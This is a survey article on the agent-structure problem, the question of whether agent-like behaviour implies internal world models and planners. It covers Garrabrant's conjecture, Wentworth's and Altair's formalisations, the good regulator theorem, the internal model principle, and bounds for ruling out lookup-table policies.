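# Simplified policy and environment classes for the agent-structure problem

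## The agent-structure problem and what a simplified version must specify

The agent-structure problem is the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure inside a system. A system behaves like an agent when it reliably steers its surroundings toward some outcome, even when those surroundings change. The usual working hypothesis is that an agent contains three parts: a world model, which holds information for predicting how the environment responds to actions; a planning part, which uses the model to compare candidate actions; and a representation of values, which is used to choose among the predicted outcomes. A chess program that searches through future positions has all three explicitly, while a thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees without any identifiable planner.

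The agent-structure problem comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to define agents mathematically. Nobody has stated it as a general theorem. Dovetail, a research group working on the problem, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" on its page *Agent structure problem*. Researchers simplify the problem by restricting the systems and environments until they can prove something, but they then have to ask whether the result is still about agents.

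Dovetail wants the answer for a practical reason. People who test an AI system observe its behaviour on some inputs and worry about the others. The companion page *Behavior versus structure* says that agent-like behaviour on a subset of inputs need not carry over to new ones, whereas agent-like structure does. If behaviour puts a lower limit on structure, a performance score is evidence of how agentic a system is. If it does not, systems can perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects those systems to be less dangerous.

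### Garrabrant's question and the lookup table

In a short forum post in August 2019, the agent-foundations researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He conceded that the question was not well specified, since he did not know what either term should mean. He thought a better question might be whether anyone can define the terms so that the implication is true, useful and in the spirit of the original. He mostly expected the answer to be no, but thought the attempt might show what the terms ought to mean.

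He saw a risk of triviality. If one defines agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, the implication is true by definition and uninformative. Definitions of structure carry the same risk. LessWrong's index page for the topic, *Agent-Structure Problem*, describes the structure as usually involving a search procedure, but with a loose enough definition of "search", almost any system that gets results will qualify.

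The question is hard because behaviour and structure are different kinds of object. Behaviour is a function, a set of input-output pairs, and two functions with the same pairs are the same function. Structure belongs to the mechanism that produces the pairs. *Behavior versus structure* gives the expressions x + x and 2x as the smallest example, and sorting algorithms as a richer one, since quicksort and bubblesort produce the same sorted lists through different steps. Every computable function has infinitely many programs that compute it. Length and running time are properties of those programs and apply to the function only indirectly, for instance as the length of its shortest program.

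Programs with different text can have the same structure. In *When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, Tyler Tracy (2024) compares an insertion sort written with nested loops to one written with recursion. The code differs a good deal, but most programmers would call both insertion sort. Tracy suggests translating every sorting program into a stricter formal language that has exactly one version of each algorithm, so that two programs share a structure when they translate to the same thing. He also notes that the translation may make the inference trivial. If it sends every program with certain observable features to "quicksort", then inferring quicksort from those features is a tautology.

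The standard difficulty for the idea is the giant lookup table. For any system that behaves like an agent, one could list every sequence of observations it could receive and the action it would take in response to each. A machine that only consults this list behaves exactly as the original does, but it has no planner and nothing one would naturally call a model.

Philosophers knew the example long before. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a sensible conversation for an hour. The number of conversations that people can type in an hour is finite, so a large and patient team could in principle list all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types out its second sentence. It does the same at every turn. Block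 concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a pun, for example, one of them thought of that pun. He adds that a designed machine with its own mechanisms for learning and problem-solving would have its own intelligence.

Block wanted a theory of intelligence, and he took the lookup table to refute the view that behaviour is enough. Garrabrant used the same observation to defend his conjecture. He argued that a giant lookup table is not directly a counterexample, because searching with an agent-like architecture may be the only way to obtain a table that behaves like an agent. A program that prints every possible table does not refute the conjecture either, since picking out the table that behaves like an agent may again take an agent. The longer version of his conjecture therefore allows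 the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention.

This reply saves the conjecture but makes it uninformative about what a particular system contains. Every neural network has human engineers and a long training process in its causal history, so every neural network satisfies the longer conjecture whatever is inside it. The alternative, which most of the later formal work needs, is to keep the conjecture about the system itself and find a principled reason to exclude tables.

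### Wentworth's restatement

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) places the question in a larger programme. A selection theorem describes which kinds of agent a selection process, such as natural selection, machine-learning training or market competition, will favour in some broad class of environments. By the kind of agent, Wentworth means its components, how they connect to one another and to the environment, and how this abstract description maps onto the physical system. The theorem need not mention selection. Coherence theorems, for instance, show that any strategy that no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximising expected utility, and one then assumes that selection removes the dominated strategies. For the agent-structure problem, the useful selection theorems are those that let us infer something about a system's internal structure from its success on a performance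 test. Coherence theorems don't allow this inference, because they establish only that the behaviour is equivalent.

*What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (Wentworth, 2021) gives an informal argument for expecting such a result, repeated from earlier work on learned optimisers. Finding a good strategy takes some search, which can happen during training or at run time. Choices made in training have to suit every environment the system might meet, while choices made at run time can use what the system has observed about its actual environment. So where the best action varies a lot between environments, and the system's observations help to predict it, selection should favour systems that do some of the search themselves. The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how varied the environments are.

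Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, then set out what a solution would have to show. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise theorem with a proof, and Wentworth wanted to keep people from solving the wrong problem. The premise is that a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. The conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches one as the system's size or the selection pressure grows. Kwa's wording lacked "robustly". Wentworth had always intended that condition, and added it after a reader, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out that simple heuristics could otherwise satisfy the premise.

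Wentworth says a system "has" a search process and a world model only if each is a module, meaning that all information passing between it and the rest of the system, apart from random noise, goes through its interface. The search process takes in a goal or problem, from a fairly broad range of possible ones, and returns a plan. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries, though he leaves the form of those queries wide open. A proof that a system behaves as if it had these modules gets, in his words, "zero credit".

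In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint described a procedure that may perform well without separate modelling and planning modules. It starts with some plan, draws a batch of possible world models at random, and scores each on the modelling objective (how well it accounts for the data). It then adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to the models that scored well, and repeats. Flint argued that this eventually arrives at the same plan as an agent that first settles its beliefs and then plans, but that the computer's memory never holds a model representing its overall beliefs. If he is right, good performance alone does not require modelling and planning to be separate. Flint granted that his version needs more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to separate the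 two. Such a theorem would depend on a resource limit as well as on performance.

Wentworth also required a framework whose environments could represent the everyday world. This excludes frameworks in which the system can see the whole state of its environment, and state machines with only a modest number of states. A proof may use any framework that plausibly applies to reality, but a disproof has to rule out all of them, since real environments have helpful regularities, such as a finite speed at which influence travels, that an arbitrary program lacks. Small settings fall short of this standard almost by design, but they can still show which assumptions a proof would need.

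### Altair's loose formalism

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) is the fullest attempt to specify the objects in the problem. Altair led a team of six at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, that hoped to find and prove a theorem but ran out of time. He says he does not yet have even a conjecture, because a conjecture must be a mathematical statement that is true or false, and most of the objects in his statement have a type but no definition. He writes that it would be equally exciting to prove the opposite, that some policy performs robustly with no agent structure at all.

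Altair reserves "agent" for things with the structure described above, and uses "policy" for anything that might or might not be an agent. A policy is any rule that maps the observations so far to an action. The term comes from reinforcement learning, but he assumes no reward signal.

The formalism starts with two machines that feed each other. The environment has a state s, from a set S. The policy has a state m, from a set M, which serves as its memory. Time runs in discrete steps, and for simplicity every observation and every action is a single bit. One step goes like this:

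1. The environment emits an observation, obs(s).
2. The policy updates its memory with the observation, to Φ_π(m, obs(s)).
3. The policy reads an action off its new memory through a function called act.
4. The environment updates its state in response to the action.

Put together, the next environment state is

s_next = Φ_env(s, act(Φ_π(m, obs(s)))).

The setup includes an observation function because success depends on the true state of the environment, while the policy receives only an observation. It also treats the policy and environment as separate. Real agents are part of the world they act on, but Altair sets that complication aside to have some chance of progress.

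The environment class, ENV, is the collection of possible worlds the policy might face. They all share the same set of states S, so that a policy's results can be compared across them, but they may differ in how the state changes and in what the policy observes. The policy class, POL, is the collection of candidate policies. Altair's notation treats them as functions, but he needs policies that have length and parts, which functions lack. The policies must therefore be represented by something like programs, circuits or automata.

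The performance measure, perf(π, t), is a single number for how well policy π has done by time t across the whole environment class. Altair leaves it almost entirely open and asks only for a common-sense condition, that if every state one policy reaches is worse than every state another reaches, the first should score lower.

With these in hand one can filter. Keep the policies that score at least r by time t, and ask what the survivors look like inside. Lookup tables will be among them, so Altair adds a cap on description length, the number of bits needed to write a policy down in a fixed language:

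POL(t, r, n) = { π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }.

A complete table needs a row for every observation sequence. With one-bit observations, the number of sequences doubles at each step, so for any fixed n the table stops fitting once t is large enough (how large depends on the language). Tracy uses addition as an example. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers has about 10^20 entries, while the procedure children learn at school fits on a page. A page-long program that adds correctly is therefore not the table. Altair hopes that whatever compresses the table is the structure of interest.

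However, a cap on length does not limit running time. Flint's entangled planner is a short loop that uses extra computation because it is untidy, so it would probably meet the cap. The cap excludes lookup tables, but it is not obvious that the remaining policies would have a separate model and planner.

Altair mentions that requiring robustness is another way to exclude tables. For any finite table, there may be a larger environment class that produces observations the table has no row for, and the table's performance should drop sharply there. Winter Cross's *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* proves a version of this idea for finite automata.

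The last object is the degree of agent structure, struct(π), a number between 0 and 1. Ideal agents score 1. Lookup tables perhaps score 0, and most policies presumably score close to 0 too, just as most random settings of a neural network's weights do nothing useful. Altair does not say how to compute struct(π).

### The limit statement and its two snags

Altair would like to be able to say: tell me how long your policy is, how long you ran it and how well it did, and I will tell you the least agent structure it must have. In symbols, he wants a function ε(t, δ, n) such that every policy of length at most n whose performance by time t falls short of the ideal by no more than δ satisfies

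struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n).

Such a function exists for free. Set ε to 1 everywhere, and the inequality says only that agent structure is at least zero. The content lies in the further demand that, for each fixed n, ε goes to 0 as the run gets longer and the shortfall disappears. (Altair's formula has δ going to infinity, evidently a leftover from the score r; a shortfall has to shrink.)

He allows that even this may fail. Some family of policies might reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure, or the answer might depend on the path along which t and δ approach their limits. As possible fallbacks, he gives versions in which only one of the two quantities changes. Both are too strong if read literally, so the joint limit is the version worth keeping. If t stays at 1 while the shortfall δ goes to zero, the ideal policy has one bit to react to and one action to choose, so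 a table with two rows is perfect and has no agent structure. If δ stays fixed while t grows, and performance lies on a bounded scale, a large enough δ admits every policy, including one that always takes the same action.

Tightening the cap on policy length, n, removes tables and lucky special cases. If the cap is too tight, however, no good policy is short enough to qualify, and the theorem is true but useless because it applies to nothing. Altair therefore requires n to be at least the length of some policy that is an agent, "whatever we mean by that". This condition guarantees that at least one agent passes the filter, but it does not exclude non-agents of the same length or shorter. It also makes the theorem's premise rely on the undefined notion of an agent, which the theorem was meant to clarify.

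The second problem is that every policy eventually fails if the required score keeps rising while t stays fixed. By time t, a policy has produced one of only 2^t action sequences, so its performance can take only finitely many values. Altair's count is for a single run. Across a whole class of deterministic environments, a deterministic policy can respond differently to different observations, so there are many more distinct behaviours (16,384 for three steps, compared with 8 in a single run), but the number is still finite and the conclusion holds. Altair therefore measures the shortfall from the ideal instead of the raw score.

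### How an easy environment class defeats the conjecture

None of this helps if the environments are too simple. Altair's example is a class of mazes without loops, where success means ever reaching the end. The policy "stay against the left wall" always succeeds, because all the walls in such a maze join up and following them leads along every corridor and so to the exit. The policy is very short and works however large the maze is, but nobody would say that it plans.

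The wall-follower is within any reasonable cap on length, and given enough time its shortfall is zero. Its agent structure is also zero or close to it, so ε in the limit statement cannot go to 0, and the conjecture is false in this setting. We learn nothing about agents from this, because a model or a plan would not have helped in these mazes.

The environment class and the performance measure must both be demanding. Making the mazes harder is not enough on its own. If they contain loops and the goal is in the middle, a wall-follower may circle forever, but a nineteenth-century method credited to Charles Pierre Trémaux still works. The walker marks each passage on entering and leaving it, prefers unmarked passages, and turns back when a path would close a loop. This involves no planning, and the memory consists of marks on the floor. Whether it counts as a world model depends on whether the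 model is allowed to be in the environment. Changing the performance measure would do more. If the score were the number of steps taken over repeated visits to the same maze, a policy that remembered the layout and worked out the shortest route would beat both wall-following and Trémaux's method.

### Weaker and stronger theorems

The limit statement is only one of the things a theorem might say. Altair lists four others:

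- Policies that do better than average have a positive amount of agent-like structure.
- The only optimally performing policy is exactly the one with agent structure.
- Agent structure is formally undecidable.
- Policies that perform well end up containing a model of the particular environment they are in.

The first claim, though it looks modest, is false in loop-free mazes, because the wall-follower beats the average policy there. The second cannot be right as stated if policies are programs, because any optimal program can be rewritten in endless ways without changing its behavior, as x + x can be rewritten as 2x. It would need a rule for when two programs count as the same, which is Tracy's problem again.

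The third form recalls Garrabrant's worry about Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, any non-trivial property of the function a program computes. The theorem seems to rule out specifying the class of agents equally well by behaviour and by features of the code that an algorithm can check. Garrabrant hoped that a probabilistic version that also considered the program's history might avoid this obstacle. Wentworth is less worried because he thinks neither real agents nor real environments are arbitrary programs.

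The fourth drops the planner and the values and covers only the world model. This loses much of what made the question interesting, but it requires defining only one component. That component is also the easiest of the three to test, since one can compare the model's predictions with what the environment does.

### Four choices

A setting must specify four things before any of these becomes a statement that is true or false. The first is the policy class. Its members may be programs, circuits, automata or something else, but they must have internal structure. Altair wants the class to be broad enough to include lookup tables, utility maximisers and whatever unfamiliar algorithms machine learning produces. If the class contained only agents, the conjecture would be trivially true.

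The second is the environment class. The class may be finite or infinite, and its environments may be deterministic or random, and fully or partly visible to the policy. They may be Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, or arbitrary computable functions. Altair would prefer an infinite class, though he is curious what results finite classes would give.

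A simplified version must also specify a performance measure. Expected utility is the natural candidate, but over infinitely many environments it requires a non-uniform weighting. Altair would give more weight to environments with short descriptions. He suspects that a weaker measure could suffice, perhaps only a ranking of states from worse to better, but does not know when a ranking of states is enough to rank whole collections of histories. Scoring policies by expected utility does not presuppose that the best ones maximise utility, since a policy can move the world up the ranking by other means.

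The fourth choice is the definition of structure, which Altair's formalism specifies least. Wentworth wants separate parts with interfaces between them. A much weaker definition would require only that someone examining the policy could recover enough information from it to predict the environment. Flint's planner might well meet this weaker definition, though it fails Wentworth's.

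## Regulators: two older theorems about controllers and models

Control theory, the study of how to hold a physical quantity at a target, produced the first proofs that success at a task requires some kind of model. Its policies are regulators, such as thermostats and autopilots. People who want a mathematical proof that a capable system must model its world usually cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 or the internal model principle of the mid-1970s. The good regulator theorem is close to trivial. The internal model principle is substantive, but it guarantees a model much smaller than a world model.

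### The good regulator theorem

The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that anyone who designs a regulator has to build a model, and that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, has to build them too. Their setting has three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. R is the regulator's action. Z is the outcome, and a known function ψ determines it: Z = ψ(R, S). A regulator is a list of conditional probabilities p(R | S), which give the chance of each action in each state. It is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

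H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so an optimal regulator makes the outcome as predictable as it can.

The proof supposes that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting a little probability toward whichever of the two outcomes is more likely overall would make the distribution more uneven and lower its entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. So in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take lead to the same outcome. Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states, in one of which the regulator tosses a coin between two actions with different results. It gets one outcome with probability 5/6 and another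 with probability 1/6, an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If it always takes the better action, the entropy is zero.

Any randomness that remains makes no difference to the outcome. Conant and Ashby treat it as unnecessary complexity and remove it, which leaves a function h from states to actions. The theorem shows only that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state. The proof assumes that the regulator sees that state perfectly and, mainly for convenience, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

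Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". But h can be any function, including a constant one. Imran Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball ends up in the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at an arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. This constant policy is a deterministic function of the hole's location, so it counts as a model of that location by the theorem's standard.

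At the other extreme, so does a lookup table, since h is just a list of states with an action for each. "Simplest" in this theorem means free of randomness, regardless of description length, so the table can be any length. The performance measure is also odd because it rewards predictable outcomes. In an example Harwood takes from Daniel Scholten, a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F scores perfectly.

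Conant and Ashby acknowledged that one could apparently establish almost any claim of this sort "simply by adjusting the definitions", but believed they had found a case worth stating. Later readers have mostly disagreed. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main result correct but trivial, and Harwood regards it as a neat fact about entropy that has little to do with models.

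### Two attempts at repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth tried to extend the result to what is inside the regulator. He first gives the regulator some data X instead of the state S. If X determines S, the old argument shows that the simplest optimal regulator's action depends on X only through S. If X leaves S uncertain and the regulator maximises expected utility, its action depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities of the states given the data. (Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the argument to outcomes that are partly random.) As Wentworth acknowledges, this shows only that the regulator behaves as if it calculates the posterior and then acts on it, which it could do without calculating the posterior.

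To get a conclusion about structure, Wentworth splits the data into two rounds. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M of it, then receives further data Y and has to act on M and Y alone. Y determines the "game", meaning which actions work well in which states. He also requires that the regulator store as little information as optimal play allows, and that the games be varied enough that whenever two values of X give different posteriors, the optimal actions differ for at least one value of Y.

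Suppose X is a morning weather report, S is whether it will rain, and Y is the noon price of a ticket that pays £1 if it does. The regulator decides whether to buy. If the price is always 50p, M only needs to record whether the chance of rain is above one half. If the price can be anything up to £1, M has to record the exact probability, because even 60% and 61% chances of rain require different decisions when the price is between 60p and 61p.

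The general proof has the same form. M must take different values when the posteriors differ, or the regulator would play some game badly, and the same value when they agree, or it would store unnecessary information. So M is the posterior, up to a choice of code. The requirement that the games vary corresponds to the non-degeneracy condition on tests used for partially observed environments.

This is a large improvement because it is a claim about the system's inside as well as its behaviour. However, Wentworth assumes a bottleneck, and his theorem describes what it must carry without giving a reason to expect that a system will have one. Without the minimal-storage requirement, a regulator that stores all of X does just as well. M also contains beliefs about a state but no information about how that state would respond to an action, and the step from M and Y to an action could be a lookup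 table.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept the claim that every good regulator has a model but changed what having a model means. Their agent and environment are two deterministic machines, with states x and y, that exchange actions and sensor values. An observer chooses a set of good joint states (x, y). The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset K that the coupled system never leaves after starting in it.

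When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states y for which (x, y) belongs to K. These beliefs update sensibly. If we apply the agent's action to each environment state it is interpreted as thinking possible, and discard those that would have produced a different sensor value from the one received, the resulting states all lie within the beliefs attributed to the agent's next state. This restates the fact that the system stays in K, so the theorem needs no further assumptions.

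Virgo and colleagues apply the theorem to a doorstop. Although a doorstop has one state and no dynamics, the theorem still attributes to it a model of its environment, consisting of a permanent belief that the door is somewhere in K. They accept this result and call the model trivial. The beliefs attributed to a detective, by contrast, change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how "intertwined" a system is with its environment, but leave that notion for future work. They also insist that the model belongs to the observer's interpretation as much as to the system. This view of models is defensible, but it makes the step from regulation to model true by definition. The agent-structure problem still needs a measure that distinguishes the detective from the doorstop.

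### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the cause of a disturbance. They set aside error-controlled regulation, which responds only after the outcome has drifted, as "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method". If a cow's brain raises heat production only once the blood has cooled, the cow will always cool a little first. Nerves in the skin can start the response earlier, as soon as cold air arrives. The internal model principle concerns error-controlled regulators, which have an advantage that Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem leaves out.

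Control theorists call the thing under control the plant, and the outside process that generates disturbances and target signals the exosystem. The error is the gap between the plant's output and its target. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) studied linear systems, where every rate of change is a weighted sum of the current variables. They proved that a controller that keeps such a system stable and drives the error to zero, even after small changes to the plant's parameters, must use feedback of the quantity it regulates. The feedback loop must also contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics (one copy for each regulated output, if there are several).

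A plant with a single variable is enough to show why. Let

x′ = −x + bu + d,

where x is how many degrees a room is above its target, x′ is its rate of change, u is the heating (negative for cooling), b is the strength of the equipment, and d is a steady flow of heat from outside. Set d = 1. Once the temperature has settled, x′ = 0 and so x = bu + d.

The constant policy u = −1 gives zero error if b = 1. If the equipment is slightly stronger than expected, with b = 1.1, it overcools and the error is −0.1. Measuring the disturbance does not help, because the policy u = −d, which responds directly to the cause as Conant and Ashby recommended, has the same error.

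Proportional control makes the action a multiple of the error. With a gain of 9, u = −9x, and the room settles at x = 1/(1 + 9b), which is 0.1 when b = 1 and about 0.092 when b = 1.1. The error hardly depends on b, but it never disappears. Raising the gain to 99 would reduce it to 0.01 when b = 1. According to *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022), research at Bell Telephone Laboratories had established by the 1930s that error feedback alone needs high gain to reduce the final error, while adding an internal model removes the error with moderate gain.

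The internal model in this case is an integrator, which changes the action at a rate set by the error, u′ = −x. The action can settle only when x = 0, where it equals −1/b, which is −1 for the expected equipment and about −0.909 for the stronger equipment. It does settle for every positive b, because differentiating the plant equation removes the constant d and leaves x″ + x′ + bx = 0, the equation of a damped spring, whose motion dies away.

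| Controller | Final error at b = 1 | Final error at b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, u = −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Proportional, u = −9x | 0.1 | 0.092 |
| Integral, u′ = −x | 0 | 0 |

When the error is zero, the controller's equation reduces to u′ = 0. The integrator is a model of a constant disturbance in the sense that the disturbance obeys the same equation, d′ = 0.

Any other linear controller that is driven by the error and eliminates it must also contain an integrator. Once the error is zero, the controller receives zero input but must keep producing the non-zero action −1/b. A linear system with no input can hold a steady non-zero output only if some combination of its internal variables stays constant by itself, and such a combination is an integrator. If the disturbance were a sine wave, the controller would need an internal oscillator of the same frequency for the same reason.

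### What the robustness requirement contributes

The constant policy's action is a fixed stored number, so it also obeys u′ = 0 and, in a weak sense, contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics. But that number has no connection to the error. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) divides the argument into two steps. If the error drives the controller, perfect regulation implies an internal model. If perfect regulation is also robust, the error must drive the controller. Robustness therefore excludes policies that succeed only because someone stored the right number in advance, much as Altair's cap on description length is supposed to exclude lookup tables.

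Some condition of this kind is necessary. Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, points out that a system whose output is zero for every input regulates perfectly but contains no model. As with the wall-follower in a maze without loops, the task is too easy to require any structure. Sontag replaces robustness with the condition that the output must react to sudden changes in the input before returning to zero, and derives from this that the system contains an internal model.

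Francis and Wonham's robustness guarantee covers changes to the plant but not to the controller. If the integrator leaks slightly, so that u′ = −x − 0.01u, an error of about 0.01 returns. The guarantee also depends on the type of disturbance. If the integral controller above, with b = 1, faces a sine-wave disturbance of amplitude 1 and frequency 1 (in radians per unit of time), the temperature swings with amplitude 1, compared with 0.71 with no controller.

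In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main obstacle to extending the theory. An integrator needs no calibration, because one equation generates every constant signal. More complicated signals require an exact replica of the outside generator, which they consider unrealistic. The principle therefore covers controllers that tolerate small errors about the plant but have exact knowledge of the type of disturbance.

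### What a copied disturbance generator lacks

The integral controller has no world model, because it contains no information about how the room responds to its actions. It is the same controller whether b is 1 or 1.1, and its final action, −d/b, is −1 both when b and d equal 1 and when they equal 1.1, so nobody could work out from the settled controller how strongly the room responds to cooling. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) makes the same distinction in general, saying that knowledge of the plant helps to stabilise the loop but that the principle requires a copy of the signal generator only. In the example, the designer needs to know just the sign of b. The theorems on finite Markov environments with many goals do recover information about how the environment responds to actions, in the form of transition probabilities, from a policy's choices.

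When the plant is nonlinear, the controller may not even contain a model of the disturbance. Bin and colleagues describe it as containing a model of the input needed to hold the error at zero, and this input need not resemble the disturbance. Such a model is closer to a sequence of correct actions than to a description of the world. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by showing that such a controller can be interpreted as a degenerate Bayesian reasoner, whose beliefs evolve over time but never change in response to its observations.

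Wonham's 2018 paper restates the principle for arbitrary sets and functions, without assuming linearity. It assumes that the whole system settles into good states, that the controller runs by itself while the system is in them, and that the controller's history reveals what the exosystem is doing. Under these assumptions, the controller's states match the exosystem's one to one.

This version is also open to the triviality objection. Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets Wonham's criteria for having an internal model of the terrain, because its length tracks the height of the ground. In *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Harwood retells another of Thobani's cases, in which high and low waves alternate every hour on a beach. The first wave throws a radioactive rock out of reach of the sea if it is high, or drags the rock to the seabed if it is low.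 One can work out whether the current wave is high or low from the rock's position and level of radioactivity, so the rock satisfies the conditions and "models" the waves, even though it controls nothing.

Harwood's own example is a pair of accurate clocks in different towns. Their states match, but moving the hands of one does not change the other. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that represent the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. These cases are less of a problem for the linear theorem than for the abstract one, because in the linear setting the disturbance does reach the controller. If d jumps from 1 to 2, the room warms and the integrator moves until the cooling has doubled (for b = 1). But the integrator responds only to the error and contains no forecast of what would happen under a different action.

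The controller also does not plan. The rule u′ = −x turns each error into a change of action without comparing alternatives, and if anyone searched for a good rule, it was the designer. The target temperature is the best candidate for a representation of values, but it is already part of the error signal that the controller receives. The setting therefore assumes a goal, so the theorem cannot show that a successful system must represent one.

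The inference from behaviour to structure works for the bacterium *E. coli*, which is plainly not a planner. When the concentration of a chemical stays constant, the bacterium adapts and its receptor activity returns to its usual level. Sontag shows that in a standard model of this process, the total concentration of receptors changes at a rate equal to the error, so it acts as an integrator, as the principle predicts. Wonham says that the principle captures only a "primitive" intelligence and leaves learning and problem-solving open.

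The result also depends heavily on the choice of policy class. A linear controller cannot branch, use a lookup table or search among plans while it runs. The class therefore excludes both the lookup tables that make the agent-structure problem hard and run-time planners.

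## Short programs and small Boolean circuits

Unlike linear controllers, programs and circuits can plan at run time, which makes them a fairer test of the conjecture, but they can also implement lookup tables. The usual remedy is to limit their size, as with Altair's cap on description length, because a table grows with every input it has to cover. Determining how many tests are enough to rule out a table takes some work, and determining what kind of program remains is much harder.

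### How many tests rule out a table

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood (2025) considers a black box that maps strings to strings. We know the length of the program inside but cannot read it. He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of each input-output pair and, given an input, searches the list for the matching output. A table for strings a billion bits long can store shorter codewords instead, with a small program translating between the two, and still count as a lookup table because each pair has its own row.

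Suppose the table has m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, so that N rows give m = 2N. A string may occur more than once, for instance when several inputs share an output. Let nᵢ be the number of times string i occurs and lᵢ the length of its codeword in bits. The length of the table is then

L = Σ nᵢ lᵢ.

The codewords cannot all be short. If the program is to tell where one entry stops and the next begins without separators, the lengths must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality,

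Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

One can think of this as a budget. A one-bit codeword uses up half of it, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and so on. The shortest table spends the whole budget, so the sum equals 1. Minimising L under this constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier, makes nᵢ proportional to 2^(−lᵢ). Since the nᵢ add up to m, it follows that nᵢ = m · 2^(−lᵢ), or

lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ).

Common strings get short codewords and rare strings get long ones. Substituting these lengths back into L gives Harwood's bound,

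L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) = m · H(P),

where P gives each string the probability nᵢ/m and H is its entropy in bits. The table needs at least as many bits as the number of entries times their entropy.

If every entry is different, each nᵢ is 1, and N tested pairs need at least 2N log₂(2N) bits. This is about 998 bits for 70 pairs and 1,015 for 71, so a 1,000-bit program that passes 71 such tests is not a table. Harwood's own example is a million-bit program that seems to append a thousand zeros to its input, where about 31,500 tests are enough to rule out a table. A real table would be longer than the bound, which leaves out the code that translates and searches. Inputs with varied outputs make the best tests, because repeated outputs take fewer bits to store.

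Harwood calls this a "(very weak!) selection theorem". It has the right form, because from a program's behaviour and one modest fact about its structure, its length, we infer something further about its structure. However, we infer only that the program is not a table. It may not compute the function we had in mind, because a different function can agree with the intended one on every input we tried.

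The bound also depends on the table storing both inputs and outputs. If the inputs come in a known order, a program can leave them out and look up each output by its position in the list, as in an array. By Harwood's accounting, the outputs alone need N log₂ N bits, so 1,000 bits can hold 140 distinct outputs instead of 70.

The saving is much greater when outputs are short. Suppose a light starts off, and a policy receives 20 one-bit reports, each recording whether someone has just flipped the switch. The policy must then press the switch if the light is on. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible histories. A table with both columns takes at least 24 million bits by Harwood's formula, while a bare list of the correct actions takes about one million. The list has no more agent-like structure than the table, so anyone who wants to exclude tables should also want to exclude the list, even if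 it is not a table in Harwood's sense.

Default actions cause a similar problem, because a lookup-table policy can take one fixed action on every input it does not list. If waiting is right for all but ten inputs, a table that lists those ten and defaults to "wait" will pass any number of tests. Harwood told a commenter he had assumed that a table returns an error, or at least something wrong, for an unlisted input.

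### Between a table and a computation

One commenter objected that Harwood's distinction is arbitrary, because tables and computations lie on a spectrum. The commenter described a program that can check whether y is the right answer for x but cannot find the answer directly, so it tries every y in turn. Another program might divide x by some number and look up the remainder in a table.

Harwood granted that hybrids exist. He replied that in the remainder case many inputs share a row, so no part of the program belongs to a particular input, and the program as a whole is not a table. It may well be shorter than the bound, but that is because it captures something real about the function. His reply to the trial-and-error case was weaker. He said that a program that can test whether y = f(x) must already have calculated f(x). The commenter rightly denied this, since one can check a proposed solution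 to an equation by substitution without knowing how to solve it.

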